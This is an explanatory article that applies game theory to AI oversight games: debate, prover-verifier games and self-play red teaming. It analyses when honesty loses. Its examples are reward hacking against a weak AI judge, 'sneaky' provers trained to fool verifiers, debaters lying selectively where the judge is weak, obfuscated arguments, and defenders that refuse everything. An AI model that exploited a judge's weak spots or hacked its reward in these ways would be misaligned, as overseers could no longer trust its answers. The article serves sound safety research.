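# When honesty loses in zero-sum training games: debate, prover-verifier games and self-play red teaming

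## What does it mean for honesty to lose in a training game?

A zero-sum training game trains AI systems by competition. Two models, or two copies of one model, play against each other, and whatever reward one gains the other loses. Researchers have proposed such games mainly to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer easily check, because an opponent rewarded for finding mistakes should find some that a human or a weaker model would miss. Whether the winner is also the more honest player depends on the rules, the judge and the information each player has.

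All of these games build on reinforcement learning. A model's policy is the rule, usually with some randomness in it, that turns an input into an output. During training, the policy produces an output, a scorer assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Whether an output is true affects training only through the scorer. If the scorer makes systematic errors, the model tends to learn to exploit them. This is called reward hacking, and it means that the reward goes up without the model doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in a model that learned mathematics from the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, where the reward rose while accuracy fell. To counter this, they gave the model an opponent.

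Models in these games often train by self-play, meaning against themselves or copies of themselves, so the opponent improves as fast as the player. Self-play produced superhuman programs for Go and chess, where the rules determine who wins, but in the games below a fallible judge, classifier or verifier decides. Honest play means stating what the model has worked out to be true and not concealing flaws it knows of, so lying, bluffing and obfuscation all count as dishonest.

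### Who plays and who keeps score

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic version of debate, in which two models see a question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements before a judge picks a winner. Each debater's reward is its chance of winning. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Newer versions are less symmetrical. Kenton and colleagues train one model both to write solutions and to criticise them. A frozen judge votes eight times on each solution. The writer receives the share r of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. These rewards add up to 1 rather than 0, but subtracting half a point from each makes the game zero-sum without changing how either side should play.

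A prover-verifier game sets a stronger, untrusted prover against a weaker, trusted verifier. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, reward the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, checked against labelled examples, and the prover for getting a "yes", whatever the right answer is. The players are therefore opponents only when the right answer is "no"; otherwise both gain from a convincing proof. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, apply the idea to language models and school mathematics, prompting one prover to play two roles. The "helpful" role earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" role earns it for incorrect solutions that do.

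Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In self-play red teaming, attacker and defender train together. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train a single policy to play both roles. It rewrites a harmful or harmless request as attacker, then answers it as defender, and classifier models score the exchange. The attacker wins if it draws out a harmful answer or gets the defender to refuse a harmless request. OpenAI now does this on a large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker against a varied population of defenders and used it in training GPT-5.6. Their game is not strictly zero-sum, since the defender must also finish its original task. A defender seldom argues for a claim, so the counterpart of a lie in these games is evasion,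 a reply that scores as safe but is of little use.

### Domination and equilibrium

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do at every point where they might have a choice. If u(a, y) is the payoff a player expects from strategy a when the opponent plays y, then a strictly dominates b when u(a, y) > u(b, y) for every y. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, give the example of an internet provider that chooses between good and poor service when no contract can bind it to either one. Poor service gives the provider a higher payoff whether or not the customer signs, so it strictly dominates good service. The customer can work this out and so does not sign.

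Weak domination is a less demanding condition than strict domination. Strategy a weakly dominates b if it never does worse and does better against at least one opposing strategy y. *Computing solutions for General Strategic Games* (Etessami) gives a small example in which two players each choose between two options, here called left and right. Both get 1 if both choose right, and both get 0 otherwise. Right weakly dominates left, but not strictly, because the two options do equally well when the other player chooses left.

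A dominant strategy is a best reply to anything the opponent might do. In an auction where the highest sealed bid wins but the winner pays only the second-highest bid, each bidder's dominant strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. The rules of that auction are enough to make truthful bidding the best strategy, and designers of training games want rules that do the same for honesty.

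Many games have no dominant strategy, and the usual way to analyze them is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. A game can have several. For example, everyone driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. Some equilibria require a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each action with probability one third.

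In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, expecting the other, the follower, to make its best reply. For example, a tax office leads when it publishes its audit rate before anyone files a return, having chosen the rate with taxpayers' best replies in mind.

### A game of truth and falsehood

In the simplest debate, two debaters, A and B, both know the right answer, and each states either it or a falsehood. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1. If one tells the truth and the other lies, the judge sides with the truthful debater with probability p. If both tell the truth or both lie, the judge can't tell them apart, and each wins half the time.

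A truth-teller facing a liar therefore has an expected payoff of p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1. The table gives A's expected payoffs, and B's are the same with the sign reversed.

| | B tells the truth | B states a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| **A tells the truth** | 0 | 2p − 1 |
| **A states a falsehood** | 1 − 2p | 0 |

If B tells the truth, A gets 0 by also telling the truth and 1 − 2p by lying. If B lies, A gets 2p − 1 by telling the truth and 0 by lying. In both cases, telling the truth earns A 2p − 1 more than lying, so it strictly dominates when p is above 1/2 and is strictly dominated when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.8, telling the truth earns A 0.6 more per game than lying, and at p = 0.3 it earns 0.4 less. At p = 1/2, every payoff is zero and the reward favors neither strategy.

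Since the lead is the same in both columns, it is also the same against an opponent who mixes truth and lies in any proportion. A debater in this game gains nothing by estimating how often the other side lies. (Poker is different: what a bluff is worth depends on how often the opponent calls.)

The outcome therefore depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues rest their proposal on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which in a game this small means p > 1/2. They say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Their experiments measure p directly by fixing one debater as honest and the other as a liar and counting how often the honest one wins.

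But a single value of p hides where the judge is weak, because no judge is equally good at everything. In an early test, Irving and colleagues used as the judge a classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels chosen by the two debaters. The successful lies clustered around claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9.

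Suppose the probability p that the judge sides with the truth varies by question. It is 0.8 on 70% of questions and 0.3 on the other 30%. When one debater is honest and the other lies, the judge is right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65% of the time. If the debaters cannot tell the two types of question apart, they effectively play the table above with p = 0.65, and telling the truth strictly dominates lying.

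Suppose one debater can tell the two types of question apart and its opponent is always honest. On the first type, the debater also tells the truth and breaks even. On the second, it lies, winning with probability 0.7 and losing with probability 0.3, for an expected gain of 0.4. Since 30% of questions are of the second type, it gains an average of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 per game. If it lied on every question, it would lose an average of 0.30 per game, so its gain depends on being honest where the judge is good.

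The gain does not depend on the opponent being honest, either. Each type of question has its own copy of the small table, so lying only on the second type strictly dominates every other plan, including honesty throughout. If both debaters can recognise the types, both end up with this plan and state falsehoods on 30% of questions. The judge would have picked the truth on three in ten of those questions if either debater had stated it, but neither does. The average reward does not reveal this, because two selective liars average zero per game, as two honest debaters do.

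A debater needs only a moderately good guess about the judge's weak spots to expect a lie to beat the truth. If it puts probability q on the judge being the second type, the truth beats a lie with probability 0.8 − 0.5q, which drops below one half once q passes 0.6.

Irving and colleagues suggest that if people judge some questions better than others, it may be enough to know which ones they cannot judge with confidence. That would work in this game, since dropping the 30% leaves a debate with p = 0.8. The bad case is when the debaters have learned to recognise the judge's weak spots and the trainers have not.

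The game is simplified. Nobody checks for lies afterwards or penalizes them, though an audit with a penalty would change the entries in the table. Both debaters also know the same things and take the same amount of time to refute a claim.

### Dominated, absent from equilibrium, or merely not alone

"Honesty loses" can mean several things of quite different strength, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

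Honesty can lose by being dominated, which means some other strategy does better whatever the opponent does. This happens in the small game when p is below 1/2, and in the two-type game for any debater that can recognise the types. If honesty is strictly dominated, it can't be part of any Nash equilibrium, because a player who gave it any probability would gain by moving that probability to the strategy that dominates it. A weakly dominated strategy can still be part of an equilibrium. In Etessami's game, for example, both players choosing left is an equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone.

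Honesty can lose in the sense that it is part of no equilibrium, even though no strategy dominates it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study debates in which fully informed debaters first give an answer and then reveal facts to a judge with limited patience. A debater's payoff is how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is. One of their examples can be reduced to two hidden bits, where the question is how likely the bits are to differ. Both debaters know the bits, so the honest answer is 0% or 100%, and each may reveal one fact. The judge starts out thinking all combinations equally likely, and so still believes 50% after seeing only one bit. A debater that answers "50%" and then reveals something irrelevant matches the judge's belief, while an honest opponent is off by 50 percentage points and loses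 by that margin. In equilibrium both answer "50%", which both know to be wrong. Honesty is still not dominated, because the true answer does best against an opponent that carelessly reveals the second bit.

In the weakest sense, honesty loses when a game has dishonest equilibria as well as honest ones. Turocy and von Stengel add an opt-out clause to the internet contract, so that the provider no longer gains from poor service once the customer has signed. Good service with a signed contract becomes an equilibrium, but poor service with no contract remains one, and players who start there have no reason to change. Anil and colleagues find the same problem in a prover-verifier game where both sides choose their strategies at once. In one Nash equilibrium the prover sends checkable proofs and the verifier checks them, but there is another in which the verifier ignores the prover. In a cruder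 example from red teaming, *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) considers a game that contains only malicious requests and counts only safety failures. A defender that refuses everything gets the best possible score, so blanket refusal is an equilibrium even though it makes the defender useless. Liu and colleagues mix in harmless requests to keep their defender from learning to refuse everything.

When honest and dishonest equilibria coexist in a two-player zero-sum game, the reward doesn't favour the honest one, because each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. The internet provider and its customer, by contrast, both prefer the good equilibrium and might find their way to it. Kovařík and Carey give an extreme example, in which the debaters argue over whether a longer string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Every bit is a 1, but the judge thinks 1s are rare. Each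 time a debater reveals a bit, the judge feels sure that no more 1s are coming, so each new 1 flips the verdict and whoever speaks last wins. If the speaking order is random, practically any answer does as well as any other, including the true one.

A dishonest debater does not need to win, only to guarantee a draw. In a symmetric zero-sum debate the equilibrium payoff is zero, so any strategy that guarantees a draw is an equilibrium strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how obfuscated arguments let a dishonest debater force a draw in classic debate protocols. These are arguments for a false claim with so many steps that nobody can efficiently find the wrong one.

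Theoretical results that count against honesty in these games usually show that honesty is missing from every equilibrium, or that dishonest equilibria exist beside honest ones, but seldom that honesty is dominated. The difference affects the remedy, because a dominated strategy will lose until somebody changes the payoffs or the judge, whereas changing the order of moves may be enough when good and bad equilibria coexist. For example, Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibrium with the inattentive verifier disappears if the verifier has to commit to its checking rule before it sees the question.

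Many of the theorems favour honesty, and these also differ in strength. Irving and colleagues hoped that in all Nash equilibria of debate both agents would try to tell the truth. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) count a protocol as a success if every equilibrium of its game leads to correct answers on almost all questions. They use Stackelberg equilibria, with the prover as leader. Kirchner and colleagues also prove a Stackelberg result, with the verifier as leader. The strongest guarantee is that honest play wins against any strategy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) has a version of this for a limited class of problems, where the side arguing for the correct answer has a strategy that does well whatever the other side does. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove that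 honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters on the broader class of problems that prover-estimator debate covers.

The last two kinds of guarantee differ in whether the winning strategy can depend on the dishonest prover. Under the Stackelberg result for prover-estimator debate, every dishonest prover loses to some opponent, but that opponent may have to be tailored to that prover. Under a dominant-strategy result, one honest strategy beats every dishonest prover. Both players keep changing during training, so an honest player with only the first guarantee has to keep adapting to its opponent. Li and colleagues argue that this makes dominant strategies a much more stable training target.

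## Why does bluffing pay when information is hidden?

Each poker player sees cards that the other does not, unlike the debaters in the small game of truth and falsehood. A bluff is a bet on a bad hand, and it makes money only if the opponent folds.

John von Neumann developed a mathematical model of poker, which he published with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, set out its rules and give a shorter solution. Two players each put one unit into the pot and receive a random number between 0 and 1 as their hand. The first player may bet a fixed amount or check. After a check, the higher hand takes the pot. After a bet, the second player either folds, giving up the pot, or calls by matching the bet, in which case the higher hand takes the pot and both bets.

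When the bet is two units, the size of the pot, the first player's only optimal strategy is to bet with hands above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check with everything in between. A third of its bets are therefore bluffs. The second player does best to call with hands above 5/9, but the first player still gains an average of 1/9 of a unit per hand. The first player bluffs with its worst hands because they would almost never win after a check, so it gives up little by betting them, whereas a middling hand may well win after a check.

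### Kuhn's three-card game

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to a game small enough that he could write out every optimal strategy. The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts in one unit (the ante) and draws a card. The players then take turns betting one more unit or passing. If both players pass, or one bets and the other calls by matching the bet, the higher card wins. A player who passes after the other has bet folds and loses the ante. The winner gains 2 units if a bet is called and 1 otherwise.

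A player should never call with a 1, which cannot win, or fold a 3, which cannot lose. Betting with a 2 is pointless, because an opponent with a 1 will fold and an opponent with a 3 will call. That leaves three choices: whether to bet with a 1 (the bluff), whether to call with a 2, and, for the first player only, whether to bet immediately with a 3 or pass and wait for the other player to bet.

If the first player passes and the second player holds the 1, the second player is certain to lose its ante by passing too. Suppose it instead bets with probability x when it holds the 1, and always bets when it holds the 3. If the first player holds the 2 and faces a bet, the hidden card was equally likely to be a 1 or a 3 before the bet, so the bet is a bluff with probability x/(1 + x). Folding loses 1. Calling wins 2 against a bluff and loses 2 against the 3, for an average of 2(x − 1)/(1 + x).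 The two options are equally good when x = 1/3.

In equilibrium, the second player must bluff with a 1 exactly a third of the time. If the second player bluffs less often, the first player should fold every 2, and the second player would then do better by bluffing with every 1. If the second player bluffs more often, the first player should call with every 2, and every bluff then loses 2 units when passing would have lost 1. A similar calculation shows that the second player should call an opening bet with a 2 a third of the time. At these rates, the second player wins an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand.

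A player is exploitable if an opponent who knows its strategy can hold it below the value it could have guaranteed. Kuhn's payoff matrix shows how exploitable the second player is if it refuses to bluff. The table gives the second player's average winnings per hand for three bluffing rates against two kinds of first player. In every row, the second player calls an opening bet one third of the time when it holds a 2.

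| Second player's bluffing with a 1 | First player opens with its 3s and folds its 2s to a bet | First player always passes first, then calls with a 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −1/18 | +3/18 |
| One third of the time | +1/18 | +1/18 |
| Always | +5/18 | −3/18 |

If the second player never bluffs, its bets always mean a 3. A first player who has worked this out stops calling them, and the second player then loses at least 1/18 per hand. Never bluffing is still not dominated, even weakly, because it is the best strategy against the first player in the right-hand column, who calls too much. Only the middle row gives the same result in both columns, so it suits a player that does not know which opponent it will face.

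The first player does not have to bluff. Kuhn found a range of equilibrium strategies for it. If it opens by betting on a 3 with probability g, it must open by betting on a 1 with probability g/3 and call with a 2 with probability (1 + g)/3. At g = 1, it bets on every 3 and bluffs with a third of its 1s. At g = 0, it opens by passing with every card, so it never bluffs, and it hopes that the second player will bet when it holds a 3.

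Bluffing makes an opponent more likely to call bets made with strong hands, so a first player that never opens by betting a strong hand has no reason to open with a bluff. Its opponent then learns nothing from its opening move. The second player can't avoid bluffing this way, because passing with a 3 after a pass ends the hand and gives up the chance to bet. The first player can therefore avoid pretending to be strong only by concealing its strong hands, so it still isn't being open.

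Raising the bet also increases bluffing up to a point, after which bluffing can disappear. Kuhn solved the game for any ante a and bet b. When the bet is between one and two antes, the second player bluffs with probability b/(2a + b), which approaches one half as the bet approaches two antes. Once the bet reaches two antes, there is an equilibrium in which nobody bluffs and the game is worth zero to both players. The first player always passes first and afterwards calls only with a 3. A player who bluffs with a 1 faces a 2 half the time and wins a, and faces a 3 half the time and loses a + b. Bluffing therefore loses b/2 on average, while passing loses a, so bluffing stops paying when b is at least 2a. A heavy enough penalty for getting caught can remove the bluff, but it works here only because the opponent holds a 3 half the time and can call without risk.

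Red teaming is the closest to this card game. In Liu and colleagues' game, the attacker knows whether its request started out harmful or harmless, while the defender sees only the wording. An attacker that disguised only its harmful requests would teach the defender to refuse every request disguised that way, much as a player who bets only when holding a 3 teaches the opponent to fold.

### When to use a secret and when to hide it

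A secret in Kuhn's game lasts for one hand. When a player holds the same secret over many rounds, acting on it reveals it to the opponent. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the theory of such repeated games in the 1960s, in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The practical problem was uncertainty about the other side's arsenal, as Aumann (1995) recounts in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*.

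Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) tested the theory in the laboratory in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, with games simple enough to solve by hand. In one game, chance picks one of two payoff tables with equal probability, and only player 1 learns which. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and one of them gets 10 points each round. Under the first table, player 1 gets the points only if the choices are Top and Left. Under the second, player 1 gets them only if the choices are Bottom and Right. If the players meet only once, player 1 should use its knowledge by playing Top under the first table and Bottom under the second. It then earns 5 points on average, because player 2 can only guess which table was picked.

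If they play for five rounds, the same strategy does badly. Player 2 sees the first move, infers the table and blocks player 1 from then on, so player 1 scores 5 points in the first round and none afterwards, an average of 1 per round. Player 1 could instead ignore what it knows and toss a coin every round, for an average of 2.5. Tossing the coin for four rounds and using its knowledge only in the last raises the average to 3.

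In a second game, player 1 should instead use what it knows from the start and let player 2 find out which table they are playing. Each table has one row that gives player 1 nothing and one that gives it 4 or 6 points, depending on player 2's choice. Once player 2 knows the table, it can hold player 1 to 4 points per round. But if player 1 ignores what it knows, it averages only 2.5 because it keeps choosing the worthless row.

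Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both games. Let p be the probability that player 2 gives to the first table, and let u(p) be what player 1 can secure per round if it plays as though it knew no more than player 2. In a very long game, player 1 can secure exactly cav u(p), the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. It does so by controlling how much its moves depend on the secret. A slight dependence shifts player 2's belief from p to a higher or lower value, with the average staying at p. If player 1 then reveals nothing more, it earns the average of u at the two new beliefs. When u is strictly concave, any such shift lowers that average, so player 1 should reveal nothing. This is true of the first game, whose u(p) = 10p(1 − p) peaks at p = 1/2. In the second, u is 2.5 at p = 1/2 but 4 at both ends, so player 1 does best by revealing the secret completely. In other games it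 does best by revealing part of it.

Jacquemet and Koessler's subjects used their information very accurately when using it was the best strategy. When the best strategy was to hide it, they could not hide it completely, but on average having the information never hurt them.

Whether a player should conceal what it knows therefore depends on the structure of its payoffs, and a zero-sum reward alone does not determine the answer. The theorem assumes that the player cares about its total payoff over many rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each game separately, so a debater has no reason to save a trick for later games. Within a debate of several turns, though, it may well have a reason to hold something back until the opponent can no longer answer.

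### Talk that nobody can check

Poker players reveal information through bets, which cost money when they go wrong. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that when the two have somewhat different aims, the sender in equilibrium reports only a range that contains the truth.

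Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants its action to match the number, and the sender wants the action to be 0.1 higher. Full honesty is not an equilibrium, because if the receiver believed the sender, the sender would add 0.1 to every report. A formula in Wolitzky's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives the most informative equilibrium, in which the sender says whether the number is below or above 0.3 and the receiver responds with the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no preference between the messages. Senders who see lower numbers prefer to say "below", and those who see higher numbers prefer to say "above". No finer report is stable with this much bias, and if the sender wants the action 0.25 or more above the truth, even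 a two-message report is unstable.

*A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) explains why talk is useless when the sender and receiver have strictly opposed interests, as in a zero-sum game. If the receiver gained by responding to a message, the sender would lose, and so would send something else. The result is babbling, where the message carries no information and the receiver ignores it. Wolitzky adds that this depends on the payoffs being exact opposites. Players who merely rank the outcomes in opposite orders may still have information worth sharing.

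Debate is zero-sum between the two debaters, but the judge is a third party who wants the right answer. When the truth is on a debater's side, that debater and the judge want the same verdict, so the babbling theorem does not apply to them and does not show that debate must fail.

Wolitzky points out that cheap talk is also uninformative when the sender wants the same one of two actions whatever the truth is. A lone advocate who wants a "yes" is in that position. If one speech produced "yes" more often than another, the advocate would give that speech whether or not "yes" was correct.

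Adding an opponent doesn't help the judge if nobody can check what the debaters say. Suppose debater A argues for "yes" and debater B for "no". Both know the truth, and the judge sees only their words. Everything A could say if "yes" were right, A could also say if "yes" were wrong, and the same goes for B. So whatever rule the judge uses, the debaters play the same zero-sum game in both cases. A zero-sum game has only one value, so in equilibrium the judge says "yes" equally often whether "yes" is right or wrong, and the verdict contains no information about which answer is right.

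Wolitzky describes how a receiver can get the truth from two informed senders by asking both and, if their answers differ, taking an action that both dislike. Neither sender then gains by lying alone. This method doesn't work in a zero-sum debate because whatever hurts one debater helps the other, so there is no action that both debaters dislike. A judge who could fine both sides could use it, but the game would no longer be zero-sum.

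In the small debate game, p was the chance that the judge sides with a truth-teller over a liar. This argument shows that p can rise above 1/2 only if the truth changes something the judge can see, such as what the debaters are able to say, how hard it is for them to say it, or what somebody finds by checking.

### Statements that somebody can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the economic theory of communication into cheap talk and models in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. The results for the second group are much more encouraging. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studies a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the customer can ask for a demonstration. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything relevant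 to the purchase, and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

Suppose quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect a 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would then gain by proving it, so buyers would take silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. The seller with a 3 would then speak up, followed by the seller with a 2. Economists call this process unraveling, and it ends with buyers correctly reading silence as a 1.

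In Milgrom's proof, the seller can always reveal everything, so any other report it chooses must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the evidence supports. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high.

There is also a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman makes only empty ones, much like the one in which a verifier ignores its prover. Milgrom rules it out by requiring the buyer to act on any relevant information it receives, even if it expected none.

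The result depends heavily on the buyer noticing that the seller is withholding information. If half of the sellers have never tested their product and cannot prove that they haven't, buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad result. Informed sellers with a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent and pass for untested sellers, whose products average 3, and buyers expect a quality of about 2.6 from anyone who stays silent. An informed seller with a 3 still gains by speaking, but one with a 1 or a 2 does not, so the unraveling stops there. An AI debater that keeps quiet about a flaw in its own argument is usually in the same position as these low-quality sellers, because the judge cannot tell whether it noticed the flaw.

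Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Buyers who do this are not fooled on average, but they learn less than they would from the full record. A judge who did not make this sceptical assumption would be fooled.

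### What a second expert adds

Unraveling requires a listener who knows what evidence could exist and what the speaker wants, and who draws the right conclusion from silence. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that such a listener may not need competing speakers. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or badly informed listener, but it becomes valuable when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the listener then needs less prior knowledge and sophistication. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the point by saying that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some speaker wants it known. A debate with assigned sides meets this condition because the truth always helps one side.

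Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two other advantages of rivals. In 1998, Hyun Song Shin showed that two adversaries, each with independent evidence and unable to lie about it, always give a decision-maker more information than a single piece of evidence that the decision-maker sees directly. The benefit comes partly from the independence of the evidence, and self-play provides much less independence because two copies of one model tend to know and miss the same things. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole studied experts for whom gathering evidence takes effort and whose pay depends only on the final decision. They found that hiring two advocates with opposed interests beats hiring one neutral investigator. This result carries over to training more easily, since a model rewarded for defeating an argument has a reason to look for its flaws.

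Competition can also make speakers say less, as an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica shows. Two companies each sell a drug that works well for any given patient with probability 0.2. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better-looking drug only if it is more likely than not to work well. Each company decides whether to publish a test that tells every patient whether its own drug will work for them. The entries are the shares of patients who buy from company 1 and company 2.

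| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 stays silent** | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| **Company 1 publishes** | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so silence is a dominant strategy and patients learn nothing. Yet both companies would sell more if both published. A company that publishes alone wins over the sceptical patients for whom its drug works, but loses every patient who learns that it doesn't work for them.

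Full disclosure becomes an equilibrium if each company can also publish the test of its rival's drug, because each would gladly do so. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this result. They show that competing speakers never reveal less than they would by colluding, whatever their preferences, if and only if each can, on its own, supply any information missing from what the others have said. For debate, this means that a debater needs to be able to expose its opponent's errors, and requiring each side to be candid about itself is a poor substitute.

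The conclusion is stronger when the speakers are also strictly opposed. Suppose either debater can, on its own, show the judge all the relevant facts in a form the judge can check. Then each can guarantee itself the payoff it would get from a fully informed judge by revealing everything. Because the two payoffs add up to a constant, no strategy, including lying, can get a debater more than that if its opponent plays well. The judge also doesn't need to work out what a debater's silence means.

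Gentzkow and Kamenica explicitly assume that the listener processes every message without effort, so no speaker can drown out another with useless ones. Real judges do not satisfy this assumption. Suppose a debater defends a false answer with a calculation of a thousand lines. If the opponent knows which line is wrong, it can point to that line, and the judge can settle the debate by checking it. If the opponent knows only that the answer is wrong, the judge may have to check all thousand. A judge with time for ten will probably miss the error, even though any single line would be easy to check.

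## When does the truth win between two fully informed debaters?

The theory of debate starts with the easiest case, in which both debaters know everything relevant to the question and the judge does not. If a calculation is wrong, for example, both debaters know which line contains the error.

### Settling a long question with a short debate

The judge's instructions can be as simple as an instruction to pick the debater that said "the most useful true thing". In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that it thinks will change the judge's mind.

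The debaters don't list the pros and cons of both places. A debater loses if it abandons its own argument, for example by switching to Hawaii. A single flaw exposed by the other side defeats an argument, however many good points came with it. The judge therefore hears only one path through all the arguments the two sides could have had.

Irving and colleagues hypothesized that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. They could show how the refutation would go for some mathematical questions, such as counting primes. Suppose debater A claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). A must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 7, so at least one of them is wrong. A gives 4 for the numbers 0 to 7, which is right, and 3 for 8 to 15, which is one too many. Debater B disputes the second count, so A has to split it,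 and gives 2 for 8 to 11 and 1 for 12 to 15. B disputes the count for 8 to 11, where the only prime is 11. A gives 1 for the pair 8 and 9, and 1 for the pair 10 and 11. B disputes the first pair, and A has to name one of the two numbers as prime. It names 9, the judge notices that 9 is 3 × 3, and A loses.

If A had said 6, B could not have won. Whichever half B disputed, A could have given the right counts for it, and at the end the judge would have checked a number that A had described correctly. Each step halves the range, so a range of 2ⁿ numbers takes n steps. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and test one number.

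The general result is about a judge that runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the complexity class P. If one debater may hand it something to check, such as the factors of a large number, it can settle the questions in NP. If a second debater may reply, it can settle questions of the form "is there a statement x that no reply y defeats?" Each further turn adds another layer:

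∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question and H is the judge, which outputs 1 for "yes". A chooses the statements marked ∃ ("there is") and B chooses the ones marked ∀ ("for all"). If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The debaters play a game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

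The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The second assumption is very strong. To count the primes among numbers of up to 300 binary digits, the judge needs only a few hundred additions and one primality test. But debater A has to know the exact count, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 2¹⁵⁰ steps, or about 10⁴⁵. The theorem also lets the designer choose a judge to suit each problem, but a designer can't tailor the abilities of human judges in the same way. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

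When the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have one debater write out the value of every logic gate in a circuit that computes the answer. The other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate it is, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit of m gates, that is log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The paper proves that for any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the length of the question.

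### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures. They trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from a few bright pixels chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Then two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither could misreport a pixel.

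A search program, not a trained model, chose the debaters' moves. It tried 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge, so both sides played close to their best. In one version, the liar had to name its false digit before the first move. It could still play a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and it won the image if it won any of those games. In the other version, the liar won if the judge ended up with any wrong digit. The table shows how often the honest debater won.

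| Pixels revealed | Liar names its digit first | Honest debater moves first | Honest debater moves second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% | 59.7% |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% |

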